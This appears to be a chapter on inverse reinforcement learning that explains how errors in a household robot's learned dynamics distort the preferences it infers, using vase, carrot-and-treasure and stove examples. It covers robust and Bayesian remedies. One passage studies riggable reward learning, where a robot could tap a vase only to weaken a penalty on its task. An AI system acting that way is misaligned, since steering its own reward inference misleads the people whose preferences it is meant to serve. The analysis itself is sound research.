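A cheaper method is to fit a single model, treat it as true, and infer the reward from it. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the two-stage approach. With the vase, it gives very different answers from averaging over both possibilities. Each entry below is the evidence for "careful", as a ratio to 1:

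| Probability that the vase is fragile | Using only the more probable model | Averaging over both models | Redrawing the model at each crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 6.2 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 25 | 19 | 24 |

With a single model, the evidence jumps from 1:1 to 25:1 as the probability of fragility passes one half, so one more transition in the log could reverse the robot's conclusion about the person. Planning with a single model is also dangerous. If the robot starts from even odds and then sees the intact vase, "sturdy" is the more probable model, and under that model walking over the vase is harmless. But the joint posterior still gives a 28% chance that doing so would break a vase the person had been careful to protect.

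The robot can also plan more cautiously than it would if it considered only the average outcome. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers a risk-averse criterion, conditional value at risk, which judges a policy by the average of its worst outcomes. If the robot considered only the worst tenth of cases, it would plan as if the vase were both fragile and valued.

Nobody can list all the possible dynamics of a real flat, so the usual substitute is an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same data. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) treats the members of an ensemble as samples of the dynamics that are plausible given the data so far. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains a pool of 100 models and maintains a probability for each. To infer preferences with such a pool, the robot could compute RLSP's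 gradient under every model and average the results, weighting each by p(P|D) p(s_0|θ,P). With 100 models, that takes 100 times as much computation as using one.

The last column of the table shows the effect of changing models partway through a simulated past, which is an easy mistake to make with an ensemble. According to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), simulations with ensembles typically pick a member at random for each step. If a simulated past did this, the vase could be fragile on one crossing and sturdy on the next. The person would then have five separate chances to meet a fragile vase, so its survival would look more impressive than it is. Each simulated past should use the same model throughout.

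Wei and colleagues use demonstrations to estimate the reward together with the dynamics the person believes in. They look for the single most probable pair, but note that approximating the full posterior is feasible. They also warn that a high reward and a falsely optimistic model of the dynamics can explain the same behaviour. Someone who keeps trying a stuck window may badly want fresh air, or may think the window is about to open. The method's prior reduces this ambiguity by favouring dynamics that fit the recorded transitions.

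### Early algorithms that avoid the model

Tossou and Dimitrakakis avoided the choice between one model and many, because their two early algorithms work directly from recorded states and actions.

The first, LRP, represents the reward as a weighted sum of features with weights w_R, and the value of each action as another weighted sum with weights w_Q. With known dynamics, the Bellman equation would link the two. LRP uses the recorded next step instead. It requires the value of each recorded action to be roughly the reward for it plus γ times the value of the next recorded action. Fitting this by least squares gives

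w_Q = C w_R

where the learner calculates the matrix C once from the recordings. The steps that actually followed take the place of P. The learner then searches for the w_R that makes the recorded actions most probable under the Boltzmann model. With a flat prior, the search can't get stuck on a false peak.

The second algorithm, LPO, omits C and fits w_Q directly to the recorded actions. This is simpler, but it produces values instead of a reward, so the result still contains the old dynamics.

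Both algorithms were inspired by Bayesian models but return only the most probable weights. Tossou and Dimitrakakis gave up full Bayesian inference to keep the computation manageable. They also tried more informative priors, which made the search harder without improving the results.

They tested the algorithms on 10 to 10,000 recorded episodes of three tasks, and where possible compared them with methods that knew the dynamics:

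- In blackjack, with 201 states, LRP outperformed the best of these rivals. Both new algorithms also needed much less computing time than the others.
- On a 32-by-32 grid where 30% of moves failed and went in a random direction, LPO was slightly ahead of every rival when recordings were few.
- In tic-tac-toe, the recordings showed a perfect player beating an opponent who moved at random. Both algorithms learned to play perfectly against a perfect opponent. Against the random one, they scored better than the player they had learned from, by taking small risks.

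The researchers scored play in the same environments, so the tests don't show whether the inferred rewards would still work under different dynamics. The grid recordings also covered the environment unusually well, because each began on a random square and failed moves took the player to places it had not chosen. Recordings of a careful person at home would have much larger gaps in coverage.

### The robot's experience and the person's past

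The log D covers where the robot has been and what it did there, but to simulate the person's past, the robot needs to predict the effects of the person's actions. A robot that vacuums the floor for a week records thousands of transitions, none of which involve a kettle or a high shelf. Lindner and Shah encountered a simple case of this problem when their random recordings contained no balanced pendulum.

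Gaps in the data can lead to bad rewards as well as bad predictions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a system that learns to infer rewards from states labelled with their rewards. When those states didn't cover every region a policy might explore, the system sometimes inferred rewards that the policy could exploit without doing the task.

A robot can look for gaps in its learned dynamics by checking where the models in its ensemble disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures disagreement as the average squared distance between each model's prediction and the mean prediction. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts simulated runs to regions where the ensemble is sufficiently certain. Restricting simulated pasts in this way has a serious drawback, because it could discard what the person really did and keep only the pasts that resemble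 a week of vacuuming. It would be safer to keep the uncertain pasts and accept a wider range of possible θ. The robot could also explore the places that plausible pasts pass through, though this would take time and might damage the furniture.

Agreement among the models can also be misleading, because they share their training data and the compressed representation in which they make predictions. If that representation omits the crack in a vase, all the models can make the same wrong prediction about the vase. *Biased Dreams* (2026), which examines the limits of estimating uncertainty from agreement, notes that researchers typically take agreement in the compressed representation as evidence that the model matches the real dynamics.

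### Different bodies

More exploration doesn't help with things the robot is unable to do. If it can't lift a vase, its log will never show one leaving the floor, and it may conclude that nobody could have chosen where this vase stands. Conversely, a tall robot that easily reaches the top shelf may infer that the person doesn't want anything up there, when the person can't reach it.

A robot can use its own experience to predict the effects of a person's actions if it models how objects respond to pushes, lifts and grips instead of how they respond to its own commands. A push of a given strength moves a vase by the same amount whether it comes from a wheel or a foot. The robot still needs to find out which pushes, lifts and grips the person is capable of, either from a designer or by watching the person.

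The person could also operate the robot by remote control, which would show what they want when they have the robot's abilities. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* formalizes a version of this in which the learner chooses the dynamics and the expert demonstrates under them. It assumes that the expert acts optimally under whatever dynamics the learner picks. A person using an unfamiliar gripper may drop several cups, and a learner with this assumption would infer that they don't mind broken cups. Giving demonstrations also takes up the person's time, whereas the appeal of inferring preferences from s_0 is that it requires nothing from them.

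### Evidence that disappears

Recording s_0 first preserves only the evidence that the robot's sensors can detect. From the doorway, it can't see inside drawers or behind the sofa. It could add such details later, provided it can show that neither it nor anyone else has disturbed them since it arrived. To show that, it needs a history for every object. The robot's own movements may also have erased some evidence before the robot noticed it, such as footprints in the dust under a table.

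The robot also can't know at the start which details will matter. A robot that records only the positions of objects may learn a week later that chairs cool down after people leave them, so a thermal image would have shown where somebody had been sitting. If the robot stores the raw sensor data, it can reinterpret s_0 with a better model, but this takes up storage and creates a detailed record of a private home.

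### Finding out that vases break

The robot's most direct way to learn whether the vase is fragile is to step on it. If the vase breaks, the robot becomes 96% sure that the person had been taking care of it, but it is too late to protect the vase.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the general form of this problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't know in advance which is which. No learner can guarantee a good result without some further assumption, so Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor. In an unfamiliar state, the learner asks for help, and the mentor shows what they would do there. The learner then applies the answer to similar states. Plaut and colleagues prove that the learner's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the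 share of steps on which it has to ask both go to zero over time.

The guarantee is weak when states can differ in many ways. If states have n dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). In the worst case, halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about four million times as many when n is 10. The state of a flat has far more than ten dimensions. Like the recorded detours, a mentor's walk round the vase would show the robot what to do but not whether the vase is fragile.

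Other methods make accidents less frequent but don't rule them out. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to detect and avoid irreversible states, and to ask for help if they entered one anyway. For example, if a robot arm pushes an object off a table, a person can put it back. The method is therefore better suited to damage a person can undo than to permanent damage, such as a broken vase. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) considers mazes with traps that end the exploration, and argues that an agent should avoid certain states at certain times. If being trapped only prevents further exploration, it is best to leave risky tests until last, but delaying a test that might break a vase doesn't reduce the owner's loss if it breaks.

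Indirect tests are often the best choice. The robot can tap the vase, weigh it, ask about it, or test a cheap glass of similar material. Using a substitute requires the extra assumption that the vase would behave as the glass did.

### When the inferred reward steers the learning

The inferred reward affects where the robot goes, which determines what it learns about the dynamics, which changes the inferred reward. A mistake can therefore persist. For example, a robot that is 63% sure the person is careful may decide always to keep away from the vase. It then never finds out whether the vase is fragile, so it stays 63% sure. Here the only downside is a detour, and an occasional harmless test, such as a tap, would show whether the vase is fragile.

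Planning can also magnify errors in the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that a policy optimised inside a learned model can exploit the model's errors, because it favours actions the model predicts will earn a high reward. The robot has also used this model to infer the reward, so a false belief that vases bounce could both keep it from recognising that the person cares about the vase and lead it to plan a route over the vase. Averaging over an ensemble of models and planning cautiously where they disagree reduces this risk, but makes the robot slower and more timid.

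A different problem arises if the robot does better by its own measure when it reaches a convenient conclusion about the reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker would bring a reward of 10 and being a doctor 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the recommendation by choosing whom to ask. If the parents agree, asking either one only reveals an answer that was already fixed.

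They call a learning process unriggable if the learner's actions can't change the reward function it expects to end up with on average. A stronger property is being uninfluenceable, which means that the reward depends only on facts about the environment:

P(R|h) = Σ_μ P(R|μ) P(μ|h)

Here h is the learner's history and μ is a possible environment. In an uninfluenceable process, the learner's actions can reveal which environment it is in but can't change which reward goes with that environment. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. In a riggable process, the learner may accept a loss under every reward function it is considering in order to push the outcome of the learning process in one direction.

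The joint posterior is uninfluenceable as long as the only evidence about the person is the recorded s_0, because both θ and s_0 were fixed before the robot arrived. In the tapping test, starting from even odds, the robot expects a 33% chance that the vase will sound fragile, which would make the robot 86% sure that the person is careful, and a 67% chance that it will sound sturdy, which would make the robot 52% sure. The weighted average is 63%, the same as the robot's confidence before tapping, so the robot can't expect tapping to push its conclusion either way.

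Using a single best model removes this protection. Suppose the log makes the vase 60% likely to be fragile. A robot that uses only the more probable model is then 96% sure that the person is careful. If it taps the vase and the tap sounds fragile, it stays at 96%. If the tap sounds sturdy, it switches models and drops to 50%. Weighting these outcomes by their probabilities under the joint posterior gives an average of about 69%. If the penalty for broken vases slows the robot's task, the robot would therefore have an incentive to tap the vase just to weaken the penalty.

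A robot that relies on s_0 alone ignores valuable evidence from what the person does after it arrives. But that later behaviour is partly a response to the robot. If the robot washes the cups every evening, the person may stop washing them, and a naive learner would conclude that they no longer care about clean cups. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) studies learners whose behaviour affects the person they are learning from, such as a vehicle that has to yield to a pedestrian while pursuing its own route. The learner and the person may have any combination of reward functions. To use such evidence at home, the robot would have to include the person's reactions in the dynamics it is learning.

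## How model error becomes reward error

A robot that has learned how a flat works by moving around in it will have some of the probabilities wrong. It may overestimate how steady a shelf is or how easy a jar is to open. Because IRL uses these probabilities to infer the reward, the mistakes carry over into the inferred preferences. Some shrink in the process, while others grow enough to reverse an inferred preference.

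### A bound on the reward error

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, studied how errors in a learned model shift the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the person's behaviour would be optimal. The learner has an estimate P̂ of the dynamics and an estimate π̂ of the person's policy, and these give it a recovered set that differs from the true one. Lindner and colleagues state the result for a fixed number of steps H. For every reward r in the true set, there is a reward r̂ in the recovered set such that

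|r_h(s,a) − r̂_h(s,a)| ≤ A_h(s,a) |π_h(a|s) − π̂_h(a|s)| + Σ_s' V_{h+1}(s') |P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)|

for every state, action and step h. As before, A is how much worse an action is than the best one, and V is the value of a state.

The dynamics term, which is the sum over next states, follows from the formula for feasible rewards. Suppose the learner has the policy right. We can then construct r̂ by keeping the V and A that belong to r and replacing only P:

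r̂_h(s,a) = V_h(s) − Σ_s' P̂(s'|s,a) V_{h+1}(s') − A_h(s,a) × 1[π_h(a|s) = 0]

The new reward belongs to the recovered set because V may be any numbers. Subtracting it from r cancels everything except the sums:

r_h(s,a) − r̂_h(s,a) = Σ_s' [P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)] V_{h+1}(s')

Taking absolute values gives the dynamics term. The reward error therefore occurs only at the states and actions where the model is wrong, and it is larger when more value depends on the next state. V can be as large as the number of remaining steps times the highest reward, so the same error in P can cause a larger reward error early in a long task than near its end.

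Lindner and colleagues' version of the policy term holds only if π and π̂ each pick a single action in every state. Suppose the person never steps on a rug, but a bad camera angle leads the learner to estimate that they do so 10% of the time. The learner must then treat stepping on the rug as optimal, so the reward has to make up the whole of A, not a tenth of it. Metelli and colleagues' original term counts the whole of A, but only for actions that the learner thinks the person takes and the person never does. Their term is zero in any state where the learner has correctly identified at least one action the person takes and attributes no false ones to them. A clear recording makes it zero in every state the person visited, which leaves the dynamics as the main source of error.

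A wrong reward does damage only when a robot acts on it. Lindner and colleagues note that an error in a hard-to-reach state has little effect on performance. But in the worst case, the loss in performance can be much larger than the reward error. Metelli and colleagues consider a robot that plans with the recovered reward in a known environment with discount factor γ. Its loss is at most 2/(1−γ) times the largest error in the value of an action, which is at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest error in the reward. With γ = 0.9, the loss could be up to 200 times the largest reward error.

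### The carrot and the treasure

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person who advises a robot on which of several paths to take. The person may prefer treasure to a carrot and still recommend the path to the carrot, because the treasure is very hard to reach.

Suppose the carrot is certain and worth 1, while the path to the treasure succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads to nothing. A person who chooses the carrot shows that p times the value of the treasure is at most 1. The treasure is therefore worth at most 1/p to them, and this limit depends on what the learner believes about p:

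| True p | True limit on the treasure's value | Learner's estimate of p | Limit the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.85 | 1.18 |

The last two rows have the same error of 0.05 in p, but this error doubles the limit when the treasure is hard to reach and barely changes it when the treasure is easy to reach. A small error in p changes the limit by about 1/p² times the error, which is 100 times the error at p = 0.1 and 1.2 times at p = 0.9.

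Inferred rewards are especially sensitive to model error when a person takes precautions against rare events. Suppose a person gives up 1 unit of reward every evening to check the stove, which removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire. For the check to be worthwhile, a fire must be at least 10,000 times as bad as the check. A learner that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 would infer a lower bound of only 1,000 times. A robot's estimates are also least reliable for rare events, since a few weeks of logged transitions will probably contain no fires.

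The learner in the first row of the table has cut the limit from 10 to 2, yet the bound of Metelli and colleagues still holds. Suppose the treasure is really worth 10, so that the person is indifferent between the paths and takes the carrot. The learner believes that the treasure path succeeds half the time, which would make it worth 5. It can keep the treasure at 10 and still explain the choice if it also gives the person a reward of −4 for setting out on that path, because −4 + 0.5 × 10 = 1. The true reward for setting out is 0, so the error is 4. The bound gives the same number, since the model is wrong by 0.4 about reaching something worth 10. (Metelli and colleagues allow rewards of either sign.)

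The learner's model error produced the −4, which the learner treats as the person's dislike of the path. Suppose somebody improves the path so that it succeeds 40% of the time, and the learner measures this correctly. The person would now go for the treasure, which is worth 4 on average. A robot that kept the −4 would value the path at 0 and take the carrot. Metelli and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every reward that explains the person's behaviour in the old environment also explains it in the new one. They consider this assumption unavoidable in their setting, because watching somebody take the best action doesn't show how much worse the other actions were.

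If only outcomes may carry reward, the learner can't put the error into a reward for the action. With the carrot fixed at 1 and coming home with nothing fixed at 0, the treasure can be worth at most 2 to explain the choice when p is 0.5. The nearest permitted reward is then wrong by 8, which is twice the bound. The bound no longer applies because it relied on a reward for the action.

There is still a good argument for using outcomes alone. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses only rewards on states because how good an action is depends on the dynamics, so a learner should not carry a reward for that action into a different world. This restriction prevents errors like the −4 but moves the error into the value of the treasure.

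### Why small errors can be serious

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if the learner's dynamics differ from the person's by any amount, even for one action in one state, the standard models of behaviour can't guarantee an inferred reward within a distance of 0.5 of the true one. The distance runs from 0 to 1, so 0.5 is a very large error. This theorem appears to contradict the bound, which suggests that a nearly correct model should give a nearly correct reward.

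They use this scale because the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers is a poor measure for rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers a lot but leaves all the person's choices between policies as they were. Conversely, a reward of 0.001 for apples is numerically close to a reward of −0.001, but one person wants apples and the other avoids them. The STARC distance, which Skalse and Abate take from earlier work with colleagues, removes these effects in three steps:

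1. For each reward, find all the others that differ from it by potential shaping or by redistribution across next states, and keep the one with the smallest numbers (the smallest Euclidean length).
2. Divide that reward by its length, so that only its direction matters.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. A reward of zero everywhere is 0.5 away from any reward that expresses a preference. For two unrelated rewards, whose directions are at right angles, Skalse and Abate also give a distance of about 0.5, but their formula gives √2/2, or about 0.71.

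The proof uses redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible next states but keeps the action's average reward the same. That average depends on the transition probabilities P, so a redistribution that preserves it under the learner's dynamics can change it under the true dynamics.

Suppose the vase on the table falls 10% of the time when somebody squeezes past, and the learner believes it falls 11% of the time. Going round the table is worth 0. The table below gives the average reward for squeezing past under four different reward functions:

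| Reward function | Reward if the vase falls | Reward if it stays up | Average at the learner's 11% | Average at the true 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's true reward | −89 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Its exact opposite | 89 | −11 | 0 | −1 |
| A good explanation of the behaviour | −88 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| A bad explanation of the behaviour | 179 | −21 | 1 | −1 |

With the true reward, the person gains 1 on average by squeezing past, so they do it 73% of the time. The learner correctly infers an average of 1 from this behavior, but it calculates the average using a probability of 11%. Both explanations at the bottom of the table fit the behavior under that calculation. The bad explanation makes a falling vase the best outcome, and under the true dynamics it makes squeezing past worth −1 on average, which reverses the person's preference.

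A robot that kept using the 11% model would not notice the mistake, since both explanations predict the right behaviour under that model. But if it corrected its estimate to 10% and kept the old reward from the bad explanation, it would behave worse even though its model of the world had improved. The robot should therefore infer the reward again from the original evidence whenever it revises its model of the dynamics.

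The figure of 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. If we measure distance under the learner's dynamics, two opposite rewards at distance 1 can produce the same behaviour in the real world, so whichever reward the learner returns must be at least 0.5 away from one of them. If we measure distance under the true dynamics, the learner's model fits two opposite rewards equally well, as in the first two rows of the table, which both look like indifference at 11%.

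Skalse and Abate also give a larger example, on a grid whose edges wrap round. On a slippery floor, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work similarly. On a dry floor the agent always goes where it intends. Two rewards on moves can be identical on the slippery floor and opposite on the dry one. These numbers have that property:

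| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally to the right | 1 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally to the left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. Watching the agent there would not reveal which reward it had. On the dry floor, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

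The theorem covers optimal behaviour, the Boltzmann model and the closely related maximum causal entropy model. A companion theorem gives the same result for a wrong discount factor. But misjudging how random the person's choices are does no harm by this measure, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

### Why both results are true

Metelli and colleagues prove that the recovered set contains a reward close to the true one. They leave the choice of a reward from that set to the IRL algorithm, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns the worst reward an algorithm could choose. At the table, the good explanation is within 1 of the true reward in both columns. This matches the bound, since a model error of 0.01 multiplied by a difference of 100 between the outcomes is 1. The bad explanation fits the same behaviour, so the data give no reason to choose the good one over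 it.

Metelli and colleagues also require every reward in the recovered set to be close to some reward in the true set. This rules out recovered rewards that explain nothing, but the nearby reward may not be the person's own. For example, someone who squeezes past the table 73% of the time might actually enjoy crashing.

The two results also use different measures of error. Metelli and colleagues compare rewards entry by entry, so an error of 1 is small next to a reward of −89. The STARC distance ignores the overall scale, so it gives a faint preference the same weight as a strong one. If the person is almost indifferent, a tiny model error can turn a slight liking into a slight dislike, and the STARC distance counts this as a complete reversal even though very little is at stake.

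Learning an accurate model is therefore worthwhile for a household robot, which the bound shows better than the robustness theorem does. But accuracy alone is not enough, and for that point the theorem is the better guide. The learner also needs a sound way to choose among the rewards that fit.

### Restricting the possible rewards

Skalse and Abate note that their negative result might not hold if the learner considered fewer reward functions, and that excluding the right ones is not straightforward. Their proof needs rewards that depend on the next state. Metelli and colleagues use rewards on states and actions, which leave no room for redistribution, but potential shaping brings the problem back. When a learner averages a shaping term over next states, it gets

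γ Σ_s' P̂(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s)

This has no effect on behaviour under P̂. Under the true P, it leaves a remainder of γ Σ_s' [P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)] Φ(s'). Since Φ can be as large as we like, even a small model error can leave a large remainder.

Rewards that depend only on the state are less sensitive to model error, at least in worlds where behaviour determines such a reward up to a constant, because there is then no invisible reward for an error in P to multiply. If some reward of this form still fits the behaviour under the wrong P, a small enough error changes the inferred reward only slightly. The treasure example shows that the error may have to be very small.

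Limiting the size of rewards also helps somewhat. If every reward lies between −10 and 10, two outcomes can differ by at most 20, so an error of one percentage point moves the average by at most 0.2. A person who gains 1 from squeezing past the table would appear to gain at least 0.8. But a person who gains only 0.1 could appear to lose 0.1, so the learner would also have to assume that the preferences it needs to infer are not too weak.

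A prior is a softer restriction. Suppose the learner has a set of likely rewards that contains the true one with probability 0.95. If its method is accurate to within ε for every reward in that set, the inferred reward is within ε of the true reward with probability at least 0.95. Skalse and Abate suggest that simple rewards could form such a set.

The prior has to suit the person, though. At the table, a robot whose prior favoured rewards close to zero would infer from the behaviour a reward of about 0.14 if the vase falls and 1.11 if it stays up. At the true 10% chance of a fall, these rewards make squeezing past worth 1.01, which is almost exactly right. But the person's real reward for a fall is −89. If the table became wobbly and the vase fell half the time, they would lose 39 on average by squeezing past, while the robot would expect them to gain 0.62.

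Better models seem to help in practice. In their longer treatment of the subject, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong assumptions about how people choose led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate assumptions reduced those errors. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) reports a direct test for dynamics. The researchers varied the size of the networks that learned the dynamics of a simulated running cheetah, from 8 to 256 units per layer, and added random noise to the simulation. They trained the policy on real transitions so that a bad model could harm only the inferred reward. Performance rose as model error fell, with clear gains from 8 to 16 to 32 units and smaller gains after that.

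### Errors that build up over simulated steps

Single-step errors accumulate when a learner simulates a past, because it uses its model many times in a row. If the model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, and a run that has gone wrong never recovers, then 82% of runs are still correct after 10 steps and 36% after 50.

Model error can make the error in a policy's estimated value grow faster than the number of steps. Lindner and colleagues show that the error in value is a sum over steps, where each term is the error in P at that step times the value of what comes next. Suppose the model wrongly moves 2% of the probability from the best next state to a worthless one, and each step can earn at most 1. The errors can then add up to 0.9 over 10 steps and 24.5 over 50, which is about 27 times the error for five times as many steps.

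In preference inference, these errors can look like evidence of what the person wanted or avoided. Deep RLSP, for example, changes each feature's reward weight in proportion to the feature's total in the backward runs minus its total in the forward runs. Suppose a vase stands in a locked cabinet where nobody can touch it, and the learned forward model wrongly gives it a 2% chance of breaking at each step. The backward runs end in the observed state, where the vase is intact, so it is intact throughout those runs. Over 10 steps, the forward runs contain an average of 1.04 steps with a broken vase. The learner therefore lowers the weight on broken vases.

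No action affects the vase, so no value of the weight can close this gap, and only the prior stops the weight from falling. With the Gaussian prior from the earlier one-step example, the weight settles at about −1.04. With 50 steps, it settles at about −18.8, so the learner infers a strong but false preference from a small error about an object the person never touched.

The exact gradient of RLSP would avoid this mistake. The simplified gradient has no correction for luck, so when the model wrongly predicts bad luck, the learner infers that the person dislikes the outcome. Errors in the backward runs have the opposite effect. If the backward model sometimes wrongly puts cups on the floor, the learner infers that the person wanted them there. Keeping the runs to 10 steps, as Deep RLSP did, limits both problems but also limits how much of the past the learner can use.

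A flawed model can also produce states that could never occur, such as a vase halfway through a shelf. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, noted that researchers usually learn the dynamics and the reward separately, which is safe only if the dynamics are accurate. A reward function that fits every real state may still give an absurd value to an impossible one, and a planner that uses the flawed model will act on that value. Talvitie derived an error bound that accounts for the reward in the states the model generates, and a method based on it greatly improved control when the model was flawed. The method was designed for rewards the agent can observe. A learner inferring preferences has no observed reward with which to correct its reward function, in real states or impossible ones.

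### Planning for a different world

One remedy is to assume that the model is wrong and look for behaviour that works anyway. Viano and colleagues consider a person and a learner whose worlds differ only in their dynamics. The learner knows its own dynamics but not the person's, and sees what proportion of time the person spends in each state. It uses maximum causal entropy IRL to find a reward and a policy that reproduces those proportions.

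They prove that the mismatch costs the learner at most

γ R_max / (1−γ)² × d

compared with a learner that watched the person under its own dynamics. Here d is the mismatch, found by adding up the absolute differences in next-state probabilities for each state and action and taking the largest total. The result also applies to a robot that learns a simulator and then matches the person's behaviour inside it. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the highest possible total is 10. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1, d would have to be at most 1/90. For an action with two outcomes, the robot would need to know their probabilities to within about 0.6 percentage points, and it would need this accuracy for every action in every state.

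A three-state example from the paper shows how the loss arises. Suppose a person trying to put a cup on a shelf drops it 10% of the time, while a robot never does. The cup then stays where it is, and each step earns 1 if it is on the shelf or −1 if it is broken. Standard IRL makes the robot match the person's results, so it has to break 10% of the cups on purpose. With γ = 0.9, it earns 7.2 on average instead of 9. The loss in this example is proportional to the mismatch, but it grows more slowly with the horizon than the general bound does.

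The robust algorithm adds an imaginary opponent. During training, the opponent takes control with probability 1−α and makes the worst available move. The algorithm repeatedly calculates how much time the combined policy spends in each state, adjusts the reward weights to bring this closer to the person's record, and retrains both players. If the opponent is in control 10% of the time, it accounts for all the broken cups. The robot's own policy then puts every cup on the shelf, and the loss disappears.

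Viano and colleagues tested the algorithm on four gridworlds and a fifth grid with a more complicated reward, varying how often the person's moves had unintended results. The standard method performed steadily worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust method continued to perform almost as well as a policy trained on the true reward. When the person's moves were reliable, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one because it guarded against accidents that did not occur. A version for continuous spaces also outperformed its standard counterpart.

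The main comparison used the best of four opponent strengths in each setting, which makes the method look better than it otherwise might. An opponent that is too weak leaves most of the loss in place, and one that is too strong makes the robot overcautious. The researchers recommend setting the strength to half the estimated mismatch, so the robot needs at least a rough idea of how wrong its model is. The method is also designed to produce a policy that works in the robot's own world, and is less useful for finding out what the person wants.

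### Caution outside the data

Offline methods work from a fixed set of recordings and can't correct their models by collecting more. Many of them discourage the policy from going where the model is unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes two such methods for a known reward. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward:

R̄(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ u(s,a)

Here u is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL instead treats any step with a large u as leading to a bad state that the agent can't leave. In both cases, the policy performs at least as well in the real world as the adjusted model predicts, if u is never smaller than the true error. A robot can't usually check that condition, because it would need to know the true dynamics.

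*CLARE* (2023) applies this caution to IRL. It alternates between updating the reward conservatively and improving the policy inside a learned model. It weights each recorded state-action pair individually to balance the benefit of using the model against the risk of model error. The resulting reward function reflects both the person's intentions and the method's conservative updates.

That mixture is useful for control but misleading about preferences. If the recordings never show the cellar, a cautious reward gives it a low value, and somebody inspecting that reward would conclude that the person dislikes the cellar. Even if the robot later learned its way around the cellar, the low value would remain until the robot inferred the reward again. It is better to keep the inferred reward separate from the penalty for uncertainty, so that the penalty can shrink as the robot learns. *Q-based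 Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 method with a risk-averse planning criterion, applies the caution when choosing a policy.

The Bayesian method of Wei and colleagues, which estimates the reward and the person's beliefs about the dynamics together, produces caution without a separate penalty. They split the probability of the recorded choices into three parts: the reward collected in the recordings, minus the value the learner expects to achieve under the estimated dynamics P̂, plus a term for model error. The last term is

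γ E[ Σ_s' (P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)) V(s') ]

where the average runs over the recorded states and actions. This is the same product of model error and next-state value as in the bound of Metelli and colleagues. A strong prior in favour of accurate dynamics makes the term negligible, because it forces P̂ to fit the recorded transitions.

The method then raises the reward of the recorded behaviour and lowers the estimated value of the learner's own policy. It can lower that value by changing the dynamics as well as the reward, but the prior keeps the dynamics from changing much wherever there are recordings. Elsewhere the model becomes pessimistic, so the learner plans as if unfamiliar actions would turn out badly.

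Wei and colleagues tested the effect of the prior on a five-by-five grid, using 100 recordings of an agent walking to the top right corner. They expressed the reward as the probability that each square was the goal, so the correct value for the corner was 1. The method gave the corner 0.41 or 0.43 with a strong or moderate prior, but 0.21 with a very weak one. A method that fitted the dynamics first and then kept them fixed gave 0.36. With the very weak prior, the learned model also allowed impossible diagonal moves, mostly toward the goal. The method had partly explained the agent's progress by learning dynamics that made the goal easier to reach than it really was.

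Their two algorithms beat the earlier methods on six of nine tests with simulated walking and running robots, and came very close to the best on two more. The exception was a cheetah task in which the data covered little of the expert's behaviour, and the researchers suspect that the algorithms were too pessimistic there. The version that estimates everything jointly was also less stable, alternating between nearly optimal and mediocre performance during training. These scores measure how well the robots moved, so they show that the policies were robust but not that the rewards were accurate.

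Evidence from more than one environment can reduce a robot's ignorance, whereas pessimism only protects the robot from it. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies rewards learned from several experts in different environments. It calls a reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if a policy trained on that reward loses at most ε, measured by the experts' true reward, under every dynamics in the set. An ε of zero is unrealistic with a limited number of recordings, and the experts' mistakes add further error.

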